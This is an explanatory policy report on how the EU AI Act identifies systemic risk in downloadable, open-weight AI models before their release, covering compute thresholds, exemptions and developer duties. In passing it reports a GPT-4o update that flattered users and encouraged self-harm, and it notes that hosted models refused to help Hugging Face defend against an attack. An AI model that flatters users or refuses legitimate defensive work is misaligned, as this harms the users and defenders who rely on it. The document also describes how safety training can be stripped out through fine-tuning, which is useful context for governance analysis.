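# Downloadable General-Purpose AI Models: Who Identifies Systemic Risk Before Release

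## What a downloadable model is, and why the moment of release matters

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, such as writing, translating and programming. ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Most people use these models through a website or an app, and a company's servers send back the answers. Some developers, however, publish the model as a set of files that anyone with enough computing power can download, change and run. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Somebody has to identify that risk, and the timing matters a great deal for a downloadable model because nobody can recall the files once the public has them.

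### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

The important part of such a release is the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Producing good weights takes a long and very expensive training run, but changing them afterwards costs much less. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, can adapt a model to a rarely supported language or a medical speciality. It can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Both uses require the files and some hardware, but no help from the developer.

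Developers offer models in roughly three ways. Users reach a hosted model only through servers that the developer or a contractor controls, and the weights stay on those servers. Much of the literature calls such models "closed" or "proprietary". The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. The developer of a fully open-source model also publishes the training data and code, so that others could in principle rebuild the model from scratch.

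Companies and newspapers often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. Most frontier releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. Openness has no single agreed definition, and the framework treats it as a spectrum that depends on which components the developer releases and under what licence. The weights matter most for risk, since whoever has them can repurpose the model. A licence can forbid certain uses, but a developer will struggle to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

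### What a developer can still do after launch

The arrangement decides how much control the developer keeps.

| After launch, can the developer… | Hosted model | Open-weight or fully open-source model |
|---|---|---|
| watch how people use it? | Yes, on its own servers | Only on its own service, if it runs one |
| block an abusive user? | Yes, by closing the account | No, once that user has a copy |
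| repair a fault? | Yes, for every user at once | It can publish a corrected version, which users may ignore |
| withdraw the model? | Yes, by switching it off | It can end its own downloads, but existing copies still work |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. A few months later OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Users were soon downloading them more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files. If testers had found the same faults in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch.

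Safeguards are also easier to remove from open-weight models. The developer of a hosted model usually adds filters that check requests and answers for signs of harm. A developer can ship the same filters with an open-weight model, but a user who holds the files can leave them out. Refusals trained into the weights are only slightly harder to remove. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a survey by the British government's testing body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a user can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes with a few dozen examples. Users can also get around a hosted model's refusals with carefully built prompts, but its developer can see some of this happening and respond.

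The largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that Tse and colleagues judge the risk of misuse at the frontier to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. This limits the danger only somewhat, because a single capable group can strip out the safeguards and pass the altered model on to everyone else.

### Why release runs one way

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional". A developer can offer a model on its own servers and publish the weights later, but it cannot publish the weights and later restrict the model to its servers. If a developer holds back weights that turn out to be harmless, researchers and businesses lose some time, a real loss that adds up if it happens with every model. If it publishes weights that turn out to be dangerous, the danger lasts for as long as anyone keeps a copy. This asymmetry is a reason to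 examine a model before publishing its weights, but it doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous or how long a developer ought to wait.

Some developers already launch a model before releasing its weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. RedMonk, an analyst firm, thinks the wait between announcement and download is growing across the industry. By its count, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, published those of Llama 3.1 after 96 days, and never published those of Behemoth. But RedMonk also thinks the reason for waiting is shifting from safety review to commercial judgement, according to a Japanese summary of its analysis, @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.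 A delay alone is therefore not evidence that anyone is testing the model.

A developer can change its policy for the next model. Meta did so in 2026, when it moved from the open Llama series to the hosted Muse Spark, but the change did not affect the copies of Llama that people had already downloaded.

### Noticing, classifying and acting

Discussions of who "identifies" a systemic risk often treat three separate tasks as one. Noticing a risk means discovering that a model can do something dangerous or that its safeguards fail. Classifying the model means determining whether it counts as a model with systemic risk under the AI Act, and therefore which legal duties apply. Acting means responding to the risk, for example by withholding the weights, repairing the model or warning its users.

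Each of these tasks can happen without the others. A doctoral student may notice a danger but have no power to classify or stop anything. The law can also classify a model in which nobody has found a specific danger, since the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. In the GPT-4o case, outsiders noticed the fault, and the developer's remedy did not depend on any legal classification.

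Four groups share the work of identifying systemic risk in the EU. The developer, normally the "provider" who is legally responsible for the model, has the weights from the start and decides when anyone else gets them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the Act. The scientific panel's 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and can vote to send it a reasoned warning about a model. Outside researchers, including academics, companies, non-profits and government institutes such as AISI, test whatever models they can access.

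### Access arrives with publication

Published weights help that last group a great deal. An outsider who reaches a model through a hosted service can usually do little more than send it inputs and read its outputs. With the weights, the same person can study the model's internal workings, check the developer's claims, fine-tune the model and attack it with the tools a real attacker would use. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) says that some of the British government institute's own safety research also requires weights.

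Open-weight models have benefits beyond research. An organisation can run its own copy of a model without sending data to anyone, and the developer can't alter or retire that copy. According to @IT, when attackers struck Hugging Face in 2026, the company asked hosted frontier models for help with its defence but got refusals, so it used one of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models.

Outsiders generally get this access at the moment release becomes irreversible. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and concluded that the model had probably been the most capable open-weight model at its release. If CAISI had found something alarming, it could have warned people, but neither it nor Z.ai could have recalled the copies already downloaded.

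Later findings have the same limitation. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch had ranked GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model on cyber tasks thirteen days earlier, so people who might misuse the ability could already download the model.

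This order is not technically necessary, because a developer can give testers the full weights in confidence before publishing them. AISI considers such full-access audits one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, along with removing harmful material from the training data. It values the audits because testing inputs and outputs alone cannot reveal what a model would do after someone has modified it. Launching a hosted version before the download gives outsiders some earlier access, but not the access to the weights that they need to test modified versions. When Özcan and colleagues surveyed release practices in July 2025, they found wide variation and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company could freely release a model that another would have considered too dangerous.

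### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Much of this is urgent because open-weight models are only months behind hosted ones, which gives the world little time to get used to an ability before anyone can download it.

Epoch AI published the most careful general estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best models in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available on their Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The gap on the index was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The test favors open-weight models, since a model counts as having caught up if it beats the older one in at least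 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

Even this may be too short. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. It also notes that the leading companies do not always release their best models. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that tests could also overstate the gap, because outside companies that host open-weight models for testers may run them badly.

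*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, provides newer figures. For each major open-weight release, it counts the days since a publicly available hosted model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale meant for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because a month had passed without a stronger open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release. Earlier flagships were also roughly two to six months behind, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and the gap has not steadily narrowed. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap for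 Chinese models could reach up to nine months, because developers there were losing access to advanced chips and to the outputs of American models. That is a journalist's projection, and Raschka's figures do not yet support it.

For cyber skills alone, AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind hosted ones, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 matched the best hosted models of four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. One of the simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it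 warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. It also does not claim that open-weight models will soon repeat the large jump it saw in two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

The latest estimate of the cyber gap is somewhat higher. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the two results don't establish that the gap widened over the summer.

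AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and it could also give people who assess models time to prepare. If testers find a dangerous ability in a new hosted model, they should probably expect a downloadable model to have it within half a year or so. They will not know from this which model it will be, or whether its developer has removed the relevant material from the training data, so they will still need to examine the model itself.

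## Which downloadable models EU law counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to a downloadable model only if it is a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". That classification depends mainly on how capable the model is compared with the best models in the world, and in practice the amount of computation used in training often serves as a proxy for capability. Publishing the weights does not by itself determine whether a model is in this class.

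Developers outside the EU have to ask this question too. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission counts a direct download as one way of placing a model on the EU market, even if the model is free. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so ignoring them is risky.

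### What the definition requires

Article 3(65), which appears in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
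- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build products and services on a model and the people who use them.

Downloadable models meet the condition about spread quite easily, because anyone can build the weights into a product, along with any dangerous ability or hidden fault they contain.

The condition about the EU market is less clear. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, note that a court could read "market" to mean only commerce. Large-scale discrimination by a model might then fall outside the definition, because its economic effects are indirect. They prefer a broader reading in which the EU market includes the rights and protections that EU law builds into it, and the definition's mention of fundamental rights supports this reading. The choice matters less for a risk like a large cyberattack,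 which would disrupt commerce and so meet the condition under either reading.

The condition about capabilities is the hardest to apply. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and the Commission confirms in its guidelines that there is no fixed level.

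It is also unclear what makes a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk qualifies if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. For example, an old model and a new one might both give some help to a person who wants to make a biological weapon, and the risk would count if the new one gave much more. This fits Article 3(2), which defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Hacker and colleagues reject a narrower reading that covers only risks unique to the most advanced models. That reading would exclude help with cyberattacks, since older models give some too. They also reject a reading that covers anything the most advanced models can do, including ordinary writing, under which almost any widespread fault in a language model could qualify.

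A rising threshold may miss risky downloadable models, because they trail the best hosted models by several months. Suppose a downloadable model gains the ability to break into a corporate network half a year after a hosted model does. By then the best hosted models may have improved again, so the downloadable model would not match them. Yet its release would be the first time anyone could use that ability without a developer watching. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem" and warn that models could lose their classification while their risks stay the same.

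I don't expect models the Commission has already classified as posing systemic risk to lose that status often, because neither Article 51 nor Article 52 automatically removes a model from the class when a better one appears.

The compute threshold does not rise by itself either. The problem mostly concerns models below that threshold, where somebody has to compare capabilities directly. A moving standard also has some merit. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier set of questions and answers from the European Commission, linked changes in the class of systemic-risk models partly to society's possible adaptation to more advanced models. The same ability is less dangerous after defenders have spent six months repairing their systems.

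### The two routes into the class

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators judge with technical tools such as benchmarks. The European Commission can also classify a model this way if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A developer can usually estimate the total before training begins, and must notify the Commission when it expects to exceed this threshold.

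The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the Act in July 2026 but did not change this threshold, which is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole Act. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make the number outdated.

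Designation by the Commission can catch a model below the threshold. The Commission bases the decision on the criteria in Annex XIII to the Act. According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, these include:

- the quality or size of the training data;
- the number of businesses and other people who use the model;
- the kinds of input it accepts and output it produces;
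- its autonomy and scalability;
- the tools it can use.

The European Commission weighs the criteria together, so a model does not need to meet them all. In guidance on AI agents, the Commission notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Counting users is harder for a downloadable model than for a hosted one, because people can run and pass on copies without telling the developer.

The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It can also designate a model whose provider should have notified the Commission but did not.

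For downloadable models, the most important difference between the two routes is probably when the duties begin. Under the first route, a provider takes on the duties as soon as its model has high-impact capabilities, which can be well before release. If the Commission instead designates the model under the Annex XIII criteria, the duties begin when it informs the provider of the decision. If the weights are already public by then, the provider must start assessing and reducing risks after it has lost control of the copies.

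*Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether a public list exists yet. The Commission's online guides to Articles 51 and 52 and its *General FAQ* do not name any models. Without a list, outsiders have to estimate a model's training compute to judge its status.

### Estimating training compute

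The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one.

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training performs on each active parameter for every token. To process a token, the model multiplies each active parameter by a value and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter.

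N counts only active parameters because many large models send each token through a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, is a good example. Its developer reported 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

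This is about a third of the threshold, so the presumption would not apply on this estimate. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 6.0 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which allows a rough check. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip would have to average about 330 trillion operations a second, which is plausible for a large training run. Reaching 10^25 would require an average of about 1,000 trillion, which is much harder to sustain.

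DeepSeek also reported that V3 performed comparably to leading closed models of its time. If that is right, a model could come close to the best models with a third of the compute that triggers the presumption. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities. Hacker and colleagues argue that more efficient training and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, have made it a worse one.

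For Mistral Large 4, the formula is more useful in the other direction. If the model activates 49 billion parameters per token, it would reach the threshold at:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 34 trillion tokens

That is a little more than twice DeepSeek-V3's training data, but it is realistic, since Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025. Determining whether Mistral Large 4 is above or below the threshold requires the number of training tokens and the compute Mistral spent on everything else, as well as the parameter count.

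An estimate based on the main training run can miss a substantial amount of computation. Under Recital 111, the total includes computation for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. The estimate leaves out these activities and some of the arithmetic that models use to relate distant parts of a text, which grows with the length of the text.

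The omitted compute would have to be very large to put DeepSeek-V3 over the threshold. Generating a token takes roughly 2N operations, because there is no backward step, so a model of V3's size would have to generate about 90 trillion tokens to make up the difference. Omitted compute matters much more for a model nearer the threshold. If Mistral spent a fifth of its compute outside the main run, Mistral Large 4 would need only about 27 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

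A model can also cross the threshold after its release. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects providers to keep monitoring total training compute. A developer could therefore publish weights trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, continue training, and cross the threshold with an update after the earlier version is already in circulation.

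### Whether high capability is enough

Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to be classified as having systemic risk, so even a model that clearly matches the best in the world would not qualify on that basis alone. Article 51(1) seems to suggest that capabilities are enough, since a model qualifies if it meets "any" of the listed conditions, but they think it has to be read together with Article 3(65), which also requires a significant impact and the potential to spread. Otherwise a highly capable model would be classified this way even if near-perfect guardrails kept it from posing a systemic risk.

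Article 52(2) gives them some support. It lets a provider argue that a model meeting the capability condition "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This exception would make little sense if high capability and systemic risk were the same thing.

The opposite reading starts from Article 51(1), under which a model with high-impact capabilities "shall be classified" as one with systemic risk. Recital 111 states more directly that a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to work out what legislators meant. Under the Commission's guidelines, too, a model enters the class as soon as it has these capabilities, and a provider that disputes its model's classification must still carry out the duties while the Commission considers its arguments.

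The Commission also does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the class, because the provider still has to assess and reduce the underlying risk. This seems right for downloadable models in particular, since users can remove the safeguards. A provider could still try to show that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, for instance with benchmark results.

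The Commission's position is stronger in practice. Hacker and colleagues explain well why the law has an exception, but Article 52 requires the provider to prove that the exception applies. The Commission does not have to show a likely route to harm before the duties begin. If it did, a developer could publish the weights while the two sides were still arguing about the evidence.

### What the open-source exemptions cover

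The AI Act exempts open-source models from only some of its requirements. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, providers of qualifying open-source models need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the models. *Article 54* also exempts qualifying providers outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. Every provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

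To count as open-source under EU law, a model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. Its provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider does not have to publish the training data, so an open-weight model can qualify.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not count as free and open-source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence for certain commercial uses. It also does not count if companies need extra permission once they pass a certain number of users, as they do under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence above 700 million monthly users. A developer may still verify users' identities for security and restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate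 unfairly.

The provider also can't charge for the model. In the Commission's view, a provider loses the exemption if users must buy support to get access, or if it offers the model only on its own website and shows them advertisements. It may sell optional support or a premium version, as long as people can still use the open model freely.

All these exemptions lapse if the model has systemic risk. EU legislators granted them to encourage research and innovation, and because they considered that published weights and information already provide a good deal of transparency. But weights do not show what the developer tested or found, so an authority would have to run its own tests to learn whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The exemptions also never covered the separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

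This leaves a gap just below the threshold. Designation exists partly to catch models there, but a qualifying provider does not have to keep the technical documentation that would help the AI Office decide which ones to examine. The Office can request information and test the public weights, but it has to suspect a model first.

### ESM3 and the limits of "general-purpose"

A dangerous specialised model can fall outside these rules because the Act applies the term "systemic risk" only to general-purpose models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, call this a regulatory blind spot.

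ESM3 is a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the missing parts. Researchers can use it to design new proteins and test many variants on a computer. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The company offers the 7 billion and 98 billion parameter versions only through its own service, with safety filters.

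Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from the first intention to the release of a pathogen. They judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and based on the model's documentation, and they did no experiments. They also cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. They argue more convincingly that the law has a gap than that ESM3 is dangerous.

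The legal question is whether ESM3 is general enough. The Act requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but does not say whether the tasks can all belong to one field. ESM3 can do many tasks, but all of them involve proteins. Recital 98 supports including it, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large training sets as general. Recital 99 supports excluding it, since its examples involve text, audio, images and video.

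The Commission's guidelines make it less likely that ESM3, which generates proteins, counts as a general-purpose model. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission also gives models trained specifically to simulate weather or physical systems as examples of models that are not general-purpose.

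Qureshi and colleagues think that ESM3 passes at least the compute part of this test, but the downloadable version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, probably doesn't. They report 1.07 × 10^24 operations and 771 billion training tokens for that model, but 6ND gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, roughly a fifteenth of the 10^23 threshold. To reach the reported figure, training the small model would take about 165 passes through the data. The 98-billion-parameter model would need only two or three, so the figure almost certainly belongs to that one.

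The downloadable ESM3 therefore seems to miss the rule of thumb on both compute and language. But under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model that misses it can still, in exceptional cases, count as general-purpose if it is general and competent at a wide range of tasks. This gives the Commission more discretion than Qureshi and colleagues suggest.

They also note that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, which shows that the legislators had biology in mind. This is suggestive but does not solve the problem, because the annex helps the Commission decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. The reference makes sense for a broad language model that can also work with biological sequences.

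Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 now, or it could revise its guidelines so that broad competence within one scientific field is enough. Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as export controls or its planned biotechnology act. They prefer designation together with new guidelines, which would be quicker than an amendment. But EvolutionaryScale could challenge a designation in court, because it would depend on a contested reading of "general-purpose". An amendment would remove that uncertainty for the next biological model.

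## What the developer must find and report before release

The AI Act makes the developer the first party responsible for identifying systemic risk. There is little alternative, since before release only the developer has the weights, the training records and the early test results. The developer has to tell the European Commission that a model in this class is coming, look for its risks, decide whether they are acceptable and explain that decision. It can publish the weights without waiting for a reply.

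### Telling the Commission about a model

Article 52, in the European Commission's text, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model has high-impact capabilities, or once the provider knows that it will. Since a provider can usually estimate training compute beforehand, the two weeks may begin before training. The notification must include enough information to show that the model meets the condition. It need not include findings about danger, which a developer is unlikely to have before training the model.

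Legislators explained the early deadline in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. They wanted the AI Office to know about new models in advance and start talking to their developers early. They thought this especially important for planned open-source releases, because it may be harder to make a developer comply after such a release. But the recital sets no earlier deadline or waiting period for these models. Article 52 also does not require the notification to mention the release plan, so the AI Office might learn that a model exists without learning that it will be downloadable.

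A provider that wants an exception for its model must argue for it in the notification, and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk if the Commission rejects the arguments. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. One plausible reason is that stronger models have since come out. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

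### The four duties in Article 55

The duties themselves are short. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the provision hosted by a non-profit that works on AI risk, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use;
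- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

Publishing the weights weakens the last two duties. A developer cannot monitor private copies, so it will hear about many incidents from journalists, researchers or victims, if at all. Cybersecurity mainly prevents theft of the weights, which is unnecessary once anyone can download them. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do most of its useful work before release, under the first two duties.

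For companies that sign it, the Code of Practice sets out how long the tests should take, which risks they must cover and when the AI Office should see the results. Article 55 does not specify these details.

### What the Code adds

Independent experts wrote the voluntary Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that providers can use it to show they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Only the Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk.

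The experts who led the drafting assumed that this chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

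A signatory starts with a framework that describes how it assesses and manages risk across its models. For each main risk, the framework defines measurable levels of capability, called "tiers", and describes the safeguards for each tier. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the company has decided in advance what it would do about a more dangerous model. The company must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached so far.

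Next, the signatory identifies the risks of the particular model. It must always examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It must use what it knows about similar models and past incidents, and relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel.

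The chapter lists features that make a risk more likely to be systemic. Open-weight release affects several of them, including how hard the harm is to reverse and whether a small number of people can cause it. The chapter also lists sources of risk, which include the release strategy and how easily attackers can remove a model's safeguards. A company that plans to publish weights therefore has to consider that plan when it identifies risks, and can't assess only the hosted version.

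The company then writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its testers must be able to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in those scenarios. For an open-weight model, those attackers include people who fine-tune it. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

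The signatory then decides whether the risks are acceptable, and may go ahead only if they are. It must leave a safety margin in case a safeguard fails or somebody switches it off. If a risk is unacceptable, the signatory must take the necessary steps, such as withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If it plans to publish the weights, withholding the model is the only one of those steps that works reliably.

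The safety margin also limits how much a developer can claim for its safeguards. Refusals that users can undo in minutes should count for very little in the decision to publish weights, though they might count for more on a hosted service. The chapter requires safeguards to be robust enough for the way the developer releases the model, and it lists not making the weights downloadable at first as one example of a safeguard.

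Finally, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. In it, the company explains why the risks are acceptable, what could make that conclusion wrong, and how it decided to proceed. It also includes the results of each evaluation, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. For a downloadable model, the most useful part may be the comparison of its risks with safeguards in place and after testers have drawn out everything it can do, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to get past the safeguards and draw out the same capabilities.

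### Nobody has to approve the report

The Code does not require the AI Office, or anyone else outside the company, to approve the report before release. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, a report counts as "confirmed" when it has the approvals required under "applicable governance procedures", which in practice means the company's own. Articles 52 and 55 don't require approval either. A company must state in its framework whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions, so it may give them a say but doesn't have to.

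The deadlines allow the AI Office to learn about a model early and see the evidence late. Suppose a signatory settles its plans for a large training run on 1 February 2027, notifies the Commission two weeks later, and publishes the weights on 1 September without launching a hosted version first. If this is its first framework, the latest dates would be roughly these:

| What the AI Office receives | The rule | Latest date |
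|---|---|---|
| Notification | Two weeks after the provider knows the model will meet the condition | 15 February |
| Framework | The company confirms it within four weeks of notifying and at least two weeks before release, then sends it within five business days | 22 March |
| Model Report | By the time the model reaches the market | 1 September |
| Model Report, with a permitted delay | Up to 15 business days later | 22 September |

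In this example, the AI Office knows for more than six months that the model is coming and has the company's general method for most of that time. But it may not see the results for this model until people are already downloading it, and the delay could add another three weeks.

A company may use the delay only if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith, and it must send an interim report straight away. The interim report must justify the release and describe any important changes in the risk landscape. It does not have to include the evaluation results, so the AI Office could read the company's conclusion weeks before it can check the evidence.

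The AI Office can still ask questions in the meantime, and a developer has legal reasons to take them seriously. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which may well deter a company from publishing weights based on a poor assessment.

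The AI Office also has few people to read the reports. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, 38 of them in the AI safety team. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for that team.

### When the weights follow a hosted launch

The Model Report is due when the company places the model on the market, which means making it available for the first time. Many developers launch a hosted version before they release the weights. If EU customers can use the hosted version in August and download the weights in September, the report is due in August.

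A company that already plans to publish the weights should cover them in the August report, because the report must describe the versions the company plans to release. The AI Office would then get the evidence before anyone can download the weights, which is an advantage of a staged release.

The case is more difficult when a company launches a hosted model first and decides to publish the weights later. The chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to update a report when something seriously undermines their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. Publishing weights would often undermine those reasons, since they may have depended on filters, account bans and monitoring. When a deliberate change to a model triggers the update, the company must finish the new assessment and report before it makes the change available.

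The argument that publication changes only who holds the model seems weak, because the chapter treats the release strategy itself as a source of risk, and its drafters wanted signatories to read the rules in light of their purpose. A company would also still have to judge the risks acceptable before making the weights available. But even on the stricter reading, it has five business days after confirming an updated report to give the AI Office access to it. It could confirm the report on Monday, publish the weights on Tuesday and share the report the following Monday.

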